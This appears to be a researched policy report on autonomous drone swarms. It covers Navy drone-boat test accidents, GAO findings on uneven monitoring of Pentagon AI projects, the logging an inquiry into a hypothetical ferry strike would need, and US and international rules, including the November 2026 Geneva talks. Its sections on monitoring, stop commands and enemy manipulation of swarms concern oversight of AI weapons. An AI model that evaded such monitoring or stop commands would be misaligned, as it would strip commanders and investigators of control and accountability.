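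The earlier accident happened on 23 June, when a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour. The drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy told DefenseScoop that a preliminary investigation had found that an "inadvertent command" turned on the drone boat's engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

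Jeans gives a broader explanation for both accidents, citing one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter. That person attributed them to software failures and human error, including failed communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment. The explanation is compatible with the Navy's preliminary finding, but neither has been confirmed. The Pentagon's innovation unit also paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not show that this software caused either accident, and L3Harris defended the product's safety.

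Both accidents happened during testing, and neither involved an attack. If Jeans's source is right, however, testing each company's product separately would not have been enough, because the faults lay partly in the connections between them. In the June case, a simple log could show who or what sent the engine command, a question the Navy left open.

### The review of ten military AI projects

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined how the Pentagon oversees its AI projects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, covers selected projects, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Officials had reported 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026.

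GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Seven respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Six had identified operational risks. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" tenets, which encourage verification and monitoring, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports.

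Some of the "don't know" answers could still turn out to be "yes". The respondents answered in the summer of 2025, when some projects were at an early stage, and GAO warns that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The answers are still worrying because testing before deployment misses so much. A swarm with a 0.5 percent risk of a wrongful attack per mission would have a 22 percent chance of completing 300 trials without one. The Pentagon would then learn the true risk only by counting wrongful attacks in use. Performance can also change after deployment. GAO noted in 2022 that AI needs continuous monitoring in case new data make it worse, according to HS Today's *‘Critical Oversight, Resources, and Provisions’ Needed for DoD Acquisitions*.

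The office responsible for helping projects with this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage, but a GAO representative said it had not done so by 22 October.

### The records an inquiry would need

After the ferry sinks, investigators would have to establish what each person and machine did during the 18 minutes between the launch and the attack. They would need at least the following:

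| Record | What it could establish about the ferry |
|---|---|
| Orders and limits | Whether the commander allowed attacks on large vessels without a closer look |
| Software and model version | Whether the tested version was the one in use |
| Sensor data | Whether passengers were visible to any drone |
| Messages between drones | Whether drone 7 received drone 4's report or any warning |
| Reassignments and bids | Why drone 7 took over, and which other drones were available |
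| The supervisor's display and inputs | Whether the countdown was visible or another window covered it |
| Synchronised times | Whether a stop command came before or after the strike |

Small timing errors can change who seems to be at fault. Suppose the supervisor did press stop, and the control station recorded the command at 18:10:05. Drone 7's last message puts the strike at 18:10:03, so the supervisor appears to have been two seconds late. But if the drone's clock was six seconds slow, the strike happened at 18:10:09, four seconds after the command. Investigators would then have to find out why the drone did not obey.

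Even a cheap clock drifts by only a fraction of a second in half an hour. The bigger danger is that someone set the clock wrongly or that it took its time from a false satellite signal. If every message is numbered, investigators can match its receipt to its sending, which must have come first. They can then put many events in order even when the clocks disagree.

With complete records, engineers could rerun the same software on the same inputs. They could then bar drones without infrared cameras from the auction and see whether the ferry survives. The replay can show that the bidding rule mattered, but engineers would need the exact software version and any random numbers the program used. If a language model helped plan the mission, they would also need its original output, because the model may produce a different plan the next time.

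### What disappears when a drone explodes

Most drones that return will not have attacked anything. Drone 7 had the best view of the ferry, but its explosive charge would probably destroy its memory. If a drone sinks, its memory may be intact but out of reach, and an enemy may recover one that washes ashore. Ukrainian investigators reported finding readable software in a crashed Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia, which shows that wreckage can preserve evidence but also that an enemy can read it.

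Sending all the recorded data before the strike is difficult. Thirty minutes of compressed video at two megabits a second takes up 450 megabytes, which fits easily on a memory card. But forty drones sending it live would need 80 megabits a second in total, possibly through jamming, and their transmissions could reveal where they are. A log of positions, labels, bids and commands is much smaller, so Drone 7 could send that log, with one picture of the ferry, to two neighbouring drones just before attacking.

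The records of neighbouring drones can help investigators work out why a drone went silent. If ten drones lost contact in the same second, jamming is a likely explanation, but if only one did, a crash or a fault in that drone is more likely.

A designer could prevent a drone from attacking until another machine confirms that it has stored the drone's record. This would protect the evidence but let an enemy block attacks by jamming the confirmation. The restriction makes most sense for attacks near civilians, where an inquiry is most likely to need the record and the commander can usually wait.

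### How secrecy limits outside scrutiny

Article 36 does not require a state to publish its review, so outsiders may not know how many trials a swarm passed, in what conditions, or whether the review covered the current version. Accounts of the California accidents relied heavily on leaked videos and anonymous sources. The victims' families in the ferry case would have even less access, because the state they accuse would hold most of the records.

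Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learned that the software confuses crowded ferries with troop carriers could sail decoys into the bay or provoke an attack on a real ferry. Companies also want to protect their designs, which can leave even the armed forces without the information they need. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned Bot Mutiny blog post about GAO's review, reports that an Air Force response to GAO's survey cited a lack of transparency about the data, algorithms or characteristics of contractors' proprietary models.

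A buyer can use the contract to require access to software versions, test results and logs, before an accident gives the supplier a reason to resist. After an attack, investigators with security clearance but no role in the programme could examine the full records. The state could then publish the number and type of trials, the sequence of events and the main cause without releasing the software or naming every weakness.

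## What rules have governments adopted, and what have they failed to agree?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so each government largely sets its own rules for swarms. The United States has a detailed public policy, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it. In November, governments meeting in Geneva gave themselves two more years to write international rules and left open whether those rules would be binding.

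### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The current public version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from 25 January 2023. It keeps the 2012 version's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can meet this standard by deciding, before launch, where and against what a weapon may act, so a person does not have to approve each attack.

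The directive relies mainly on checks before a weapon reaches the field. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised these checks as meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within a geographical area, allows people to end its operation and resists enemy manipulation. Testers would have to try decoys and jamming on the whole swarm in the bay.

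Senior officials also review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the earlier review and the under secretary for acquisition for the later one. Some weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected;
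- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases or vessels against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones, with the same restriction on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review when a military need is urgent, but not the separate legal review.

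Senior officials would normally have to review a swarm that is allowed to attack any armed boat in the bay for 30 minutes. They would not have to review one whose operator selects every boat, even if its software could later pass an attack to a drone with a worse camera. The requirement is less clear when an operator draws a box around twelve boats on a screen. If that counts as selecting a specific group of targets, senior officials might never examine the design.

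### NSPM-11 and the missing update

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gives the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year. The update must fit a broader policy of adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers" to its use.

NSPM-11 also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A human on the loop could meet that definition by watching an attack and stopping it if necessary, so the memorandum does not push the Pentagon towards requiring human approval of each strike. It also does not order the Pentagon to drop the directive's standard of human judgement.

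The memorandum also bars suppliers from keeping the ability to disable an AI system, or to change it materially without government approval. A company that discovered its swarm software was mistaking ferries for troop carriers would therefore have to persuade officials to act. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators.

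Gallego objected to the short deadline. He feared that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing friendly troops or local civilians, and that an ally would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Losing that access would be serious for a landing force that depends on allied ports. He asked Hegseth whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the Pentagon group developing such weapons had staff working on civilian harm.

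As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive. It may have issued one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 version remains the best public guide to US policy, and any claim about what has changed is speculation.

### Who would approve weapons for the new command?

On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up its own component command.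 Creating the command requires legislation, but its planners say that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

The command's approved mission stresses speed, scale and low cost, whereas the senior review under Directive 3000.09 brings in officials who do not run the programme they are judging. The deadlines Vincent describes cover the command's powers, robotics careers and the choice of a commander, but not who would review its weapons. The command will have to justify each new autonomous weapon to the under secretaries if they keep that role, but if the updated directive gave it to the command, the organisation responsible for fielding swarms quickly would also decide whether they were ready.

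In July, Hegseth had already ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). More central management could make it clearer who is responsible for a fleet's software, but it could also mean that one poor decision affects every service's drones.

### Other governments' policies and practice

At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the November conference, Russia called human control important but insisted that each state should choose its forms and methods, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This position excludes very little. For example, operators apparently cannot stop Russia's V2U drones after launch, but Russia could still claim to control them by choosing when and where to launch them.

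China has narrowly defined the weapons it objects to. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it described autonomous weapons as lethal machines that act without human intervention throughout a mission, cannot be stopped, attack regardless of the target and learn beyond human expectations. A swarm with a working stop command would fall outside that description. At the September meeting, China supported developing rules under the existing convention but did not commit to binding ones. Its broadcast of the Atlas swarm was evidence of what China can build but gave little information about what its commanders may authorise.

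The United Kingdom's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like the US standard, it does not require a person to approve each attack. In September the British delegation asked for a mandate with broad support and did not call for a treaty. The Royal Marines' 2021 swarm exercise involved no reported attack, so it doesn't show how Britain would apply its policy to an armed swarm.

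Ukraine was among the governments that supported a new protocol or could accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukrainian forces already use drones that finish an attack on their own after an operator approves the target, and Ukraine has reportedly tested fully autonomous ones. It can support future limits while using such weapons, but its experience may make it reluctant to accept a rule that would leave its drones ineffective under jamming.

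Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that Israel opposed the proposal for binding rules. Taiwan is not a member of the UN or a party to the convention, so it had no say in the decision. Thunder Tiger's tests are a company's work and do not show what Taiwan's government would allow an armed swarm to do.

### The November conference and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. At the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had formally proposed negotiations, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

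Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that government experts would spend two years developing an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop". The experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate does not commit governments to accept one. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it "watered-down".

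Support looks stronger outside the consensus system. According to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument in a resolution that the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved in October. The committee can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind governments. At least 35 of the 163 states must be outside the convention, which has only 128 parties. Supporting negotiations also demands less of a government than accepting any resulting limits.

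Governments could negotiate outside the convention. States that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines failed to get one under the convention, so they wrote a separate treaty in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined it. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain the states that signed it and perhaps put pressure on others, but several leading developers of swarms might stay out. Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

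### The case for and against a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that autonomous weapons are spreading faster than diplomats can act. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year negotiation and warned that armed forces could come to depend on these weapons before any limits existed. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office fears armed groups and criminals could acquire autonomous weapons that target people.

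Austria also warned that many separate national approaches could undermine international law, and that more discussion without a negotiating mandate would not settle the remaining disputes. The first warning has some force for swarms, because lawyers who agree that the law of armed conflict applies still disagree about whether half an hour of swarm operations in a bay counts as one attack or several. Two allied navies could therefore use the same swarm under different rules.

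Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions because existing law already applies to weapons that use AI. It also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Some of them might, if they recognised targets more reliably than frightened people do. That possibility is a reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, though it hardly justifies allowing ones whose effects nobody can predict.

Türkiye opposes using the experts' text as the basis of any treaty. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, it also argued that the text's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

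Verification is a harder problem for supporters of a treaty. An inspector can count missiles, but two drone boats that look identical may run different software, and an update could remove the need for human approval of each attack. Other states might not find out until after an attack, if at all. A treaty could still require legal reviews, test records and logs, and it would give allies a common standard for their own forces, but it would offer much less assurance about an enemy determined to cheat.

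### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk from design to use, and provisions on responsibility. People must be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

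Agreement on these elements did not commit anyone to a treaty. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention, just over half, that were ready to negotiate from the draft. Austria complained that a few delegations then brought major changes to the text in the final week, and that important paragraphs disappeared. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a separate proposal by the chair, dated 31 August, on the paragraph describing the weapons, so even the definition was still under discussion four days before the group adopted its report.

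The July draft gives more detail about what the experts had been considering, though not all of its wording was kept. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a ban on using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. The draft also called for realistic testing in varied conditions, and for systems that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

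The ICRC supported the draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions:

- **A ban on targeting people.** Nobody could develop or use an autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
- **A limit on targeting objects.** Autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

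The ICRC doubts that an autonomous weapon could reliably spare civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces or criminals would eventually use weapons designed to target people. It says attacks on objects need a limit because, for example, a bus that carries soldiers could return to civilian service before the strike. Drafts as late as December 2025 included this limit, but the July version did not.

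### The draft rules applied to a coastal swarm

The table applies the July draft, with and without the ICRC's additions, to several uses of a swarm during a landing. The general law of armed conflict would still apply in every case.

| Use of the swarm | July draft | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack soldiers on a beach by detecting body heat | No specific ban | Banned |
| Attack a known class of warship in a closed bay | Allowed with human control and testing | Allowed with the same conditions |
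| Attack "armed boats" among a fishing fleet | Open to interpretation | Banned for fishing boats with added guns |
| Attack incoming missiles | Allowed with human control and testing | Allowed with the same conditions |
| Attack only boats that a person has selected | Probably outside the definition | Probably outside the definition |

The July draft, as the ICRC describes it, gives no acceptable error rate, and the "armed boats" case shows why this is its main weakness. A commander could argue that a 30-minute limit and a marked boundary make the swarm's effects predictable enough. A critic could reply that nobody can anticipate the effects if half of the alarms may be fishing boats, and both could claim to be following the draft.

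The ICRC's limit on objects is clearer, but an enemy could exploit it. An autonomous swarm would have to leave an armed fishing boat alone, even during an attack. The landing force could still attack the boat if a person selected it as a target. If the enemy jammed the link to the swarm, the force would have to rely on its crewed ships and their guns, and the rule that protects real fishermen might endanger people in the landing craft.

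The ban on targeting people is also unclear in some cases. The ICRC would allow attacks on crewed warships because the target profile describes the vessel. But software might label a small boat "armed" only when it detects people holding rifles on the deck. The presence of people would then help trigger a strike on the boat, and governments could disagree about whether the target profile describes a boat or represents people. The same question would arise for a gun on the beach if the software found it by recognising the crew around it.

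It is also unclear whether a swarm is one weapon or many. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Forty drones that share information and divide tasks could fit that description as a single system. Testers would then have to show that the whole group is predictable, including after it loses drones or splits up. If each drone counts as a separate system, a manufacturer might only have to test the drones one at a time.

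The requirement for control and human judgement does not specify whether a person must approve an attack in advance or be able to veto it once it is under way. A commander might satisfy the requirement, as Türkiye interprets it, with a carefully limited order before launch. A stricter government could demand that someone be able to stop the attack, which would rule out drones that keep attacking after jamming has cut their link. Negotiators who want to settle this will have to specify what a drone must do when it loses contact.

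Neither of the ICRC's additions would necessarily have saved the evacuation ferry. If the commander had authorised attacks on any vessel carrying troops, the limit to military objects would have forbidden the order, because a ferry carrying soldiers is a target only because of how it is used. But an order covering only purpose-built landing ships could comply with the limit, and the software could still mistake the ferry for one. Preventing that error would depend on the testing requirements and on whether a person had to look at the ferry before the drone attacked.
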